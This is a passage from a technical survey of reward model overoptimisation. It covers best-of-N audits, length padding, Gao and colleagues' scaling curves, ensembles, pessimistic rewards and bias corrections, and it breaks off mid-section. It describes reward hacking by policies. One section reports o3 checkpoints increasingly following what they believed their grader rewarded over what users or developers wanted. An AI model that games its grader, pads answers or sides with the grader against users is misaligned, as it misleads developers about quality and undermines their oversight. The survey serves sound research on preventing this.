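Gui and colleagues propose an audit that uses labelled answers and splits the prompts in half. On one half, it compares the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 with the average accuracy. If the top four are worse, it caps N at the value that worked best on that half. It then tests on the other half whether the cap helps.

On the six programming failures, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32. Across all 65 combinations, the gain was 0.85 points because most needed no cap. A softer rule, which picks answers at random but favours higher scores, also gained 9.2 points on the six and did about as well overall.

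Ordinary ranking accuracy would have found the same problems. In predicting where a cap would help, the audit's measure had an AUC of 0.98 and ranking accuracy had 0.97, a difference that could easily be chance. In the six failures, the reward models ranked only 39% to 54% of pairs correctly, so they could barely tell good programs from bad ones. This collection did not contain the hidden failure seen in the simulations, where a grader ranked well overall but badly at the top. Unlike ranking accuracy, the audit also estimates the N at which the harm begins.

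The spread of the highest scores, which needs no labels, was a poor guide, with an AUC of 0.36. Yano and colleagues propose another rule that needs no labels. It fits two bell curves to the scores for a prompt, assumes that the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers, and stops sampling when its formula predicts that more samples would favor wrong answers. On data where best-of-N had been losing accuracy, this did better than continuing to sample. But the assumption that correct answers score higher on average would make the rule unreliable with a reward model like Starling 7B, which ranked most programming pairs the wrong way round.

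Auditors cannot establish that best-of-N selection is reliable when N is larger than the number of answers they examined per prompt. Suppose one answer in 100,000 contains some odd text that always gets the highest score, and all such answers are wrong. Best-of-32 would almost never return one, but best-of-1,000 would return one 1% of the time, and best-of-100,000 would do so 63% of the time.

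## How optimisation changes what a score means

A grader's scores are calibrated for a particular pool of answers, and training a model on those scores changes the pool. Suppose writers who know more also write more. Half the answers in the grader's training data are long and worth 6, and the other half are short and worth 4. A grader that scores answers only by length, giving long ones a 6 and short ones a 4, makes no errors on this pool, so its scores are both calibrated and unbiased.

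A policy trained on these scores learns to write only long answers. If it does this by padding answers that would have been short, all its answers score 6, but half are still worth 4. The average score rises from 5 to 6 while average quality stays at 5. A score of 6 now overstates quality by one point on average, and answers worth 4 score two points too high, so the grader is neither calibrated nor unbiased. An unbiased grader stays unbiased when the mix of good and bad answers changes, but only if answers of a given quality keep getting the same average score.

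Best-of-N also favours long answers, but it picks from answers the writers produced anyway, and the long ones among those really are worth 6. If a program selects by score alone, the mix of answers at each score is the same after selection as before, so a score that was calibrated for each prompt stays calibrated. The same is true of the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its score and the prompt. Both methods put more weight on the highest scores. Actual training can do this too, but it can also change what kind of answer gets a given score, as padding does.

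### A reward that predicts quality and still lowers it

Putting more weight on high scores can do harm by itself. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, models the reward as a weighted sum of the chance that an answer is acceptable and a spurious feature that raters happened to like. Suppose the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, respectively, and the starting policy writes three kinds of answer.

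| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Chance of being acceptable | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Weak | 49% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Polished nonsense | 1% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.68 |

The reward predicts quality well on this pool because it ranks good answers above weak ones and nonsense is rare. The next table shows the ideal policy for different sizes of the KL penalty.

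| KL penalty (β) | No training | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Acceptable answers | 70% | 85% | 74% | 53% | 21% |

As optimisation gets stronger, it first replaces weak answers with good ones and then replaces good answers with nonsense, while the reward keeps rising. In an example from an appendix by Gans, optimising a predictive reward likewise raises true acceptance at first and then lowers it. Acceptance starts at about 74% and falls below that only under very strong optimisation, when β is less than about 0.008.

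### The gold-reward experiments

The best-known measurements of this rise and fall come from Gao and colleagues. Their gold reward model, the stand-in for human judgement, had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. The smaller models trained on these labels had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues rescaled each small model's scores to fit the gold model's preference probabilities on held-out pairs. This roughly calibrated the scores for the starting policy's answers, but the gap between these scores and the gold scores still grew as optimisation continued.

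The gold score followed simple curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gain in gold score was close to

- d × (a − b × d) for best-of-N
- d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak.

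Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-N using data up to N = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000. Best-of-N has a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, so the test raised the maximum KL divergence from 5.9 to 10.0.

They interpret *a* as reflecting ordinary noise and *b* as reflecting answers unlike those the reward model trained on. They give the example of a reward model trained only on data in which longer answers are better, which therefore keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers where short ones would have been preferred.

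b fell smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, since with fewer the reward models barely beat chance. Training four times on the same data made no difference to the gold score, while using four times as much data improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. Their policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

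### Later versions of the experiment

Direct alignment methods train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so there is no grader to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) still found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score, and that the formula has half the error of a quadratic curve.

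Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with larger models and studied the effect of the amount of data, for which the 2022 work had found no clean rule. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their small reward models had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with each reward model at any N up to 8,192.

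The peak gain grew roughly in proportion to √(log M). For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve proportional to log M explained 99.0%, so there is little evidence for choosing between the two curves. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

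Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper bound for a simplified model in which the true qualities of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the KL divergence the policy may use, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the bound, so they recommend letting K grow with log M.

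Their experiments used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates the ideal policy under a KL penalty. Neither method changes the mix of answers at a given score for a given prompt, so the results don't cover a policy that learns to pad its answers.

### A grader that kept its calibration

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration while a policy was training. For all 100 steps of their main run, the grader's average score stayed between 4 and 6 percentage points below the true share of correct answers. The policy's answers to test problems grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens on average. The extra length probably helped and wasn't just padding, because a policy trained on the answer key reached almost the same length, 1,049 tokens.

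The policy trained on the grader's scores solved 76.8% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 76.9% for the one trained on the answer key and 72.2% before training. The policy trained with the judge that had nearly twice the calibration error solved 75.5%. The 1.3-point difference between the grader's policy and the judge's is within the uncertainty of a single run, so the experiment doesn't show that better calibration led to a better policy.

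These runs were short, the policy had only 1.7 billion parameters, and a wrong answer to a maths problem is hard to disguise. The runs show that calibration can persist through some training, but they provide little evidence about long runs on tasks where a polished answer can be mistaken for a good one.

### Evidence that the writer can manipulate

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022), the economists Frankel and Kartik argue that when people can alter the evidence about themselves, a designer should give that evidence less weight than the best predictor would.

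Suppose that a designer scores people on one piece of evidence, and that people game it more when it counts for more. Let w be the weight on the evidence, and measure everything as a distance from the average:

evidence = quality + w × gaming ability

score = w × evidence

If quality and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the mean squared error of the score is (1 − w)² + w⁴. The table compares several values of w with the weight that would best predict quality from the evidence people produce under each one.

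| Weight used | Best predictor's weight | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

The score is calibrated at a weight of 0.68, because the best predictor would use the same weight. But the error is lowest at a weight of 0.59. A smaller weight makes people game less, so the evidence becomes more informative, and this gain outweighs the slight loss from underusing the evidence. The best score is therefore deliberately uncalibrated, and someone who scores one point above the average is really about 1.26 points above it.

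The theory assumes that the designer commits to a rule, that people know the rule and respond to it, that they differ in their ability to game it, and that gaming doesn't change their quality. Some of these assumptions fit a trained policy well. Freezing the grader commits the designer to a rule, and the policy's response has the right form. If a feature such as length follows a bell curve, the ideal policy under a KL penalty shifts the feature's average by the weight on that feature times its variance, divided by β, so doubling the weight doubles the shift.

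If a policy pads every answer to a prompt equally, the padding adds the same amount to every score, and subtracting the group average removes it. Padding makes the scores less informative only if the policy pads some answers more than others.

Frankel and Kartik's designer wants accurate scores, whereas a developer who trains a policy wants better answers. If the policy can lengthen answers at will, the reward for length should equal the improvement that lengthening causes. In the padding example that improvement is zero, even though long answers in the original data were worth two points more than short ones. Gao and colleagues describe the same situation, in which length and quality go together only because informative answers tend to be longer. A selector that chooses among answers from writers who had no incentive to pad should still give long answers the full two points. So the best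 score for selection can be the wrong reward for training, even when both are based on the same evidence.

### Taking length out of the score

Several methods try to remove the credit for length after the grader has been trained. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) treats a reward as the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length. It estimates the bias by averaging the rewards of answers of similar length, then subtracts it. A more robust version fits a smooth curve instead of taking plain averages. Neither version needs new labels.

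On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models give the better of two answers a higher score, the smooth version raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points across 33 models. Results for individual models ranged from a loss of 1.02 points to a gain of 9.22. A fixed penalty per character raised accuracy by 2.18 points on average.

The method assumes that quality is unrelated to length. In the padding example, it would give every answer a 5. Padding would then no longer raise the score, but every score in the original pool would be off by a point. Huang and colleagues call the method "calibration", but it can make a score less calibrated in the sense used here.

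Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, edit the reward model's internal activations instead. They average the activations for long correct answers and, separately, for short correct answers to the same questions. They use the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length, and remove that direction from each answer's activations before the model computes a reward.

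They tested this on five reward models, using each to select the best of 64 answers. For general instructions, the average absolute correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. For grade-school maths, it fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Some newer reward models needed the opposite correction. Their developers had overcorrected for a preference for long answers, so being wordy made a correct answer more likely to lose to a wrong one. This kind of edit worked less well on other biases. Even on questions they could otherwise get right, the reward models preferred a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems.

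### When one correction leads to another bias

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, they trained Llama-3.2-3B on a reward model's scores minus a penalty for each token, using four random seeds for each penalty size.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
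| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |
| AUC of stated confidence (correct against wrong answers) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and without the length penalty the policy's confidence and accuracy stayed where they were before training. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected optimisation from length to confidence. Reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores, and hedging also makes answers longer.

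A simpler possible explanation is that the length penalty alone causes these changes, because a shorter answer has less room for both reasoning and hedges. A run with the length penalty as the only reward would show how much the reward model contributes. Whatever the cause, a developer who checked only length would have counted the correction as a success.

The same paper retested the length correction of Huang and colleagues with best-of-N on five reward models. With all prompts pooled, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and the bias remained within prompts. On general instructions, four of the five models now favoured short answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction. On grade-school maths, all five favoured long answers,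 and the accuracy of one model's choices fell by 3.6 points.

The two correlations can differ because prompts differ. Suppose that each extra hundred words adds a point to an answer's score, but answers to prompts that need more words tend to score lower. The two effects can cancel over the whole pool, so a correction fitted to the pool removes nothing. A policy can still gain a point on any prompt by adding a hundred words.

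Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no test on a fixed set of answers can always show whether training will succeed or do harm, even if the test uses every answer's true quality. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers but different starting policies. Training succeeds in two of them, though in one it also strengthens another bias. It does harm in the other two, in one by strengthening another bias and in the other without strengthening one.

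They therefore recommend using the corrected grader in best-of-N sampling or a short training run, and measuring how true quality and other features change, including at least length, confidence and agreement with the user. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough such evidence to show that it had removed a bias without strengthening another. Even this test can miss features that nobody thought to measure.

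### Policies that side with the grader

In all these cases, a policy could learn high-scoring habits by chance, without any concept of a grader. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might no longer hold if policies became able to manipulate a reward model deliberately, which theirs could not do.

More recent work tests whether a policy acts on what it believes its grader will reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader would reward.

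This makes it more realistic to assume, as Frankel and Kartik do, that people know the scoring rule and respond to it. A policy that acts on its beliefs about the grader may exploit an error as soon as it learns of the error, without first being rewarded for it by chance. The grader's accuracy on earlier answers would then be a poor guide to its accuracy on later ones.

The experiment doesn't show that the grader's scores had lost calibration or that o3's work had got worse. The researchers taught the models about the conflict, and a policy that follows its grader does no harm where the grader is right. The result also doesn't favour either calibrated or unbiased scores, because such a policy could exploit errors in both.

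### Refitting the grader

The obvious remedy is to label some of the current policy's answers and refit the grader to them. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their reinforcement learning curve. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and refits before each one, every stage contributes (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)), and the total gain is

d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

Refitting therefore adds b × d × log k. Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount, so the benefit per refit falls. Refitting doesn't change a, so it doesn't reduce the loss from ordinary noise. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same after each refit and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

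A small refit can bring scores closer to how often the answers are right. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a two-number correction on maths answers and applied it to other subjects. On code, answers with an uncorrected score above 0.9 were right only 74% of the time, and the expected calibration error after the maths correction was 0.142. Refitting on 100 labelled code answers reduced the error to 0.090. On graduate-level science questions, refitting reduced it from 0.088 to 0.075. They also propose refitting for the hard maths problems on which their grader was overconfident. But a two-number correction normally keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't stop a grader from scoring padded answers above better ones.

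To fix that, the developer has to retrain the grader itself, and the current policy's answers may be the wrong data for it. In the padding example, the policy now writes only long answers, which are worth 5 on average. A grader refitted to them learns to give long answers a 5, which restores calibration. But the new labels don't cover short answers, and if the grader still gives those a 4 because of the old data, long answers still score a point more. The developer also needs labels for answers that the policy has stopped writing, such as unpadded versions of its current ones. These would be worth 5 too, so a grader trained on them as well would stop rewarding length.

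Repeated refitting also settles on a different weight from the best fixed rule. In the example based on Frankel and Kartik's theory, suppose the designer starts with a weight of 1 and, after each round of gaming, switches to the weight that gives the best predictions on the latest data. The weights are 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73 and so on, settling at 0.68. The score ends up calibrated, but its error is about a tenth higher than with the best fixed weight, 0.59.

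Finally, refitting only brings the grader closer to its labels. In the 2022 experiments, the gold model's labels were right by definition, but human labellers sometimes prefer answers that only appear to do what they wanted. As a policy gets better at producing such answers, each new round of labels trains the grader to reward them.

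## Scoring below the best estimate and improving accuracy at the top

Refitting a grader takes new labels. Until they arrive, a developer can lower the scores of answers that the grader may have misjudged. The earlier argument that the posterior mean is the best reward, however uncertain it is, holds only if the estimate is right for every kind of answer the policy might write. Developers usually check calibration over a whole pool of answers, which doesn't show that the estimate is right for each kind.

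Suppose 99 of every 100 answers with a score of 8 are of familiar kinds and worth 8.02 on average, while the other is of an unfamiliar kind and worth 6. The score of 8 is calibrated. A policy that learns to write only the unfamiliar kind still scores 8, but its answers are worth 6. Optimisation favours overrated kinds of answer, so a developer who can't label them all may do better to score unfamiliar answers below the calibrated estimate, an approach called pessimism. Pessimism guards against faults that nobody has found, while feature corrections deal with known faults, such as a preference for length.

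### A reward set by an adversary

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a pessimistic reward from an imaginary contest. The grader reports a probability distribution p for an answer's reward r instead of a single score. An adversary may replace p with a worse distribution q, but pays β times the KL divergence between them. The answer's reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

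minimum over q of E_q[r] + β × KL(q from p)

The adversary's best choice, q*, multiplies the probability of each r by exp(−r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Any other q gives a total that is higher by β times its KL divergence from q*. Substituting q* gives

pessimistic reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

If p is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the reward becomes

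μ − σ²/(2β)

With β = 1, an answer with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1 gets 6.5.

The formula contains three simpler rules for combining the scores of several reward models. Suppose four reward models give answer A a 9 and a fifth gives it a 4, while all five give answer B a 7. A's scores have a mean of 8 and a variance of 4.

| β | Very large | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | Close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
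| A, exact formula | 8 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 4 |
| A, mean minus variance/(2β) | 8 | 7.6 | 6 | −2 | No lower limit |
| B, either formula | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The reward is the mean of the five scores when β is very large, because the adversary then has no effect, and the lowest of the five when β is close to 0. The exact formula reduces to the variance penalty when the scores follow a bell curve. Under the exact formula, A gets a higher reward than B only if β is above about 2.6.

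At β = 0.2 the variance penalty gives A a score of −2, although no reward model scored it below 4. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives little information about the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate from five scores, with a typical error of about 71%.

They use the same β for the adversary and for the policy's KL penalty, so a policy that may move further from its starting model also faces more pessimism. This default is convenient, but they acknowledge that the two values can differ, so the developer still has to choose the size of the penalty.

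The same framework also has an optimistic branch, β log E[exp(r/β)], which adjusts the mean upward instead of downward. For a bell curve, it gives μ + σ²/(2β). The formula comes from treating an answer with reward r as "optimal" with a probability proportional to exp(r/β), then averaging over the possible values of r. At β = 1, A's reward is 8.8 under optimism, 5.6 under pessimism and 8 under the posterior mean. If A really has an 80% chance of being worth 9 and a 20% chance of being worth 4, it is worth 8 on average, and choosing B gives up a point. Pessimism makes sense only as protection against those probabilities being wrong.

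Scoring below the best estimate protects against grader errors only if the stated uncertainty is calibrated, so that answers with a larger stated variance have larger errors. If every answer to a prompt has the same variance, the penalty for uncertainty subtracts a constant and changes nothing. If the grader states low variance for its worst mistakes, the penalty pushes the policy toward them. Ordinary preference training is a poor source of uncertainty estimates because a single choice per pair doesn't show how divided annotators would be. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the Brier score on labels that record how confident the annotator was, but they offer no experiments.

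*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on labelled examples to set the width of its ranges. It then reweights GRPO's advantages to limit the influence of unreliable rewards, and reports better calibration and less reward hacking on three preference datasets. Conformal ranges are dependable for answers like the labelled ones, but a policy may stop writing such answers as it trains.

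### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of these rules on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They copied the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Their main ensemble had five 44-million-parameter reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

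For best-of-N with N up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score still peaked and then fell when the selector used the ensemble's mean, but it did not fall when the selector used the worst-member rule or the variance penalty.

In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced the fall, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. With a single reward model, preventing the fall required a KL penalty of 0.2, which considerably reduced the policy's final performance. Coste and colleagues also found that, with noisy labels, the variance across the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty. Training on the mean had let the policy drift toward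 answers that some of the models overrated.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

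This variety made pretraining seeds more useful than fine-tuning seeds. In tests on summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the starting policy 90% of the time for an ensemble with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for a single reward model. Taking the mean score usually worked as well as any other rule, and taking the lowest score did worse overall. The ensembles also did better when judged by a separate language model that had not been trained on the preference data, but that model detected more reward hacking in reinforcement learning than the larger reward model did, so the larger reward model had probably shared some of the errors.

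The members of the ensemble shared some errors. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries and led to more copying from the original post. Training for factual accuracy produced short summaries that left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the members of an ensemble tend to score borderline cases differently, but far from the training data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

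The formula for averaging graders shows why a variance penalty can't detect error that the graders share. If each grader's error has variance σ² and any two graders' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their scores around their mean averages only (1 − ρ)σ², because the shared error moves all the scores together.

| Five reward models | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible disagreement | 0.80σ² | 0.20σ² |
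| Actual error variance of the mean | 0.36σ² | 0.84σ² |

As the members' errors become more alike, the penalty shrinks while the error it should cover grows.

### Marking down unfamiliar answers

A developer with one reward model can penalise unfamiliarity directly. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network, without labels, to predict the reward model's internal features from the text of ordinary answers. The network predicts badly on answers unlike those, so they use its squared error as a measure of unfamiliarity and subtract a multiple of it from the reward.

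They tested this on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with N up to 512. They trained the small network only on answers to training questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In the table, the first number is the best accuracy at any N and the second is the accuracy at N = 512, both in per cent.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
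| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty nearly removed the decline on GSM8K, and the result did not depend much on the penalty's weight. Predicting a random network's features instead, as earlier work on exploration had done, helped much less.

The rule in the last row ignores the reward and picks whichever answer looks most familiar. On the two harder benchmarks, it beat both rules that used the reward. This makes the other two rows harder to interpret, because on those benchmarks the experiment mainly shows that the reward model was bad at identifying correct answers. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, the reward model favoured a wrong answer that did not follow the required format, while the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place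 among 1,000 to first.

Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified linear setting. They assume that true quality depends only on features the reward model scores correctly. Other features can raise an answer's score but not its quality, so pessimism has no downside in this setting.

In practice, scoring below the best estimate does have a drawback, because it marks down good but unusual answers, such as a new proof technique or a surprisingly fast algorithm, along with the bad ones. Yu and colleagues criticise methods that keep the selected answers close to the policy's usual ones for holding back all unusual answers equally. Their own penalty is more selective, but it can't distinguish brilliant unusual answers from bad ones either.

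When a person can check an uncertain answer, checking it is often better than penalising it. In the example with five reward models, suppose the 80% and 20% chances for A are right. Choosing A is then worth 8 on average, and choosing B is worth 7. If a person checks A first, then chooses A if it is worth 9 and B otherwise, the average rises to 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6. This is 0.6 points more than choosing A unchecked, so the check is worthwhile if the time and effort it takes are worth less than 0.6 points.

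### Relying less on the highest score

Hedging is a milder response that relies less on the scores without marking down any particular answer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies a version called soft best-of-N, which picks among N candidates at random with probabilities proportional to exp(score/t). With t = 1 and two candidates that score 8 and 7, it picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. As t approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N, and as t grows, it approaches choosing uniformly at random.

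Another version, best-of-Poisson, draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, generates that many candidates, and keeps the one with the highest score. It has one setting to tune, and its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the smallest possible for the same average score. The simplest hedge is a fixed cap on N, like the one from the tail audit of Gui and colleagues.

To choose the setting, Khalaf and colleagues need the true quality of a sample of answers. For soft best-of-N, they look for the value of t at which quality and score rank have zero covariance among the selected answers. A positive covariance means that favouring high scores more strongly would still help, while a negative one means that the selector already favours them too much.

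The procedure relies on a theorem that is too general, which is that for any bounded true reward, average quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. Suppose answers are correct only if their scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. Best-of-N is then correct 40% of the time at N = 1, 61% at N = 3, 5% at N = 50 and 99% at N = 5,000, so accuracy changes direction twice. Gui and colleagues prove the correct version, in which average quality under best-of-N changes direction at most as many times as the curve of average quality against score rank. A tuning procedure that assumes only one change of direction could stop at the wrong one.

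In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the true reward fall as the score rose within the top 5% of scores. For N of about 50 or more, soft best-of-N with the best t achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. They also trained reward models on a gold model's labels, following Coste and colleagues, and hedging again avoided the decline. But hedging still makes the highest-scoring answer the most likely to be selected, however implausible its score.

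### Merging scores that differ only by noise

A grader can also do harm by separating answers that are equally good. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call this oversensitivity and propose measuring two things separately:

- Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two answers gets the higher score.
- Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers get the same score, within some tolerance.

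One example is the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several right answers because the tournament includes doubles. One reward model, Skywork V1, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic but −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It scored Jack Sock, a wrong answer, slightly higher than Farah, at −18.8. Across all the answers in this example, the model put right answers clearly above wrong ones 83% of the time, but its specificity was only 25%.

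A policy can learn from fixed differences like these, for example to name only famous players. GRPO makes this worse because it can turn near-ties in score into advantages as large as those from real differences. If merging gives every answer in such a group the same score, all the advantages are zero.

Viswanathan and colleagues' method needs no new training. It runs the reward model four times on each answer, randomly switching off 2% of its units, to estimate how noisy the score is. It then groups answers whose rewards probably lie within a set distance of each other, and replaces each score with the rank of its group. On a benchmark with many equally good answers, this raised specificity for all four reward models but somewhat reduced their discriminative ability.

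| Reward model | Specificity before and after (%) | Discriminative ability before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4, 52.5 | 99.2, 97.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2, 50.4 | 98.1, 96.0 |
| GRM | 41.4, 78.5 | 97.0, 82.6 |
| ArmoRM | 35.4, 56.0 | 93.3, 85.4 |

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, using each reward model with and without merging. Across two KL penalties and three benchmarks, merging did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and worse by that much in none. This is a loose test because each setting had only three runs. In one comparison on MATH, a set of competition problems, merging lowered average accuracy from 51.6% to 33.4% because one run failed. This counted as no difference because the runs varied so much.

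Merging often limited the damage from training instead of improving the policy. With ArmoRM and the larger KL penalty, the model scored 45.1% on MATH after training with merging, compared with 20.8% after training without it and 47.2% before any training. Viswanathan and colleagues also warn that merging may slow learning, since it can erase small but real differences. If a reward model's score for a bad answer hardly changes when some units are turned off, the error will remain, just as an ensemble keeps errors that all its members share.

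### Telling excellent answers from good ones

All these methods limit the harm from a grader's errors at the top of the range. The alternative is to make fewer errors there. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, support this with a theorem about the ideal policy under a KL penalty. They measure true quality by an answer's rank, from 0 to 1, and assume that the grader's score is a function f of true quality that leaves the overall distribution of scores unchanged. The policy's average quality is then

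∫ f⁻¹(u) × e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du

where u is the score and both integrals run from 0 to 1. The policy's KL divergence depends on β but not on f. With β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores carries 63% of the weight, and with β = 0.02 it carries 99%. The table gives the policy's average quality for three graders.

| Grader's ranking | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Right everywhere | 0.90 | 0.98 |
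| Wrong way round within the top tenth, right elsewhere | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Right within the top tenth, wrong way round elsewhere | 0.64 | 0.97 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that errors among the highest scores are the main cause of overoptimisation, and that ranking the best answers correctly is enough to guide training.

The assumption that the score is a function of true quality is strong. It requires equally good answers to always get the same score, which rules out random noise, length bias and oversensitivity. If f is also one-to-one, as in the table, a developer who knew f could undo it and recover the exact quality of every answer. The recovered score would be both calibrated and unbiased, which no noisy grader can achieve.

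The first conclusion doesn't need this assumption. For a noisy grader, one can replace f⁻¹(u) in the formula with the average quality of answers at score rank u, and the top ranks still get most of the weight. The second conclusion is less secure, because in the table's last row no answer from the bottom 90% can get a top score. A noisy grader sometimes gives a poor answer a top score, so it must keep bad answers out of the top as well as order the good ones.

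To improve accuracy at the top, Zhang and colleagues use rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. An answer's reward is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric for each prompt, then compares two strong answers and adds or refines criteria to distinguish them. For example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until the rubric included a new criterion for saying that urgent imaging was needed.

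They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 health prompts and compared it with Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse pool from several strong models. The last column shows how often the rubric's scores matched GPT-4.1's choice between two strong answers, on a sample of training prompts.

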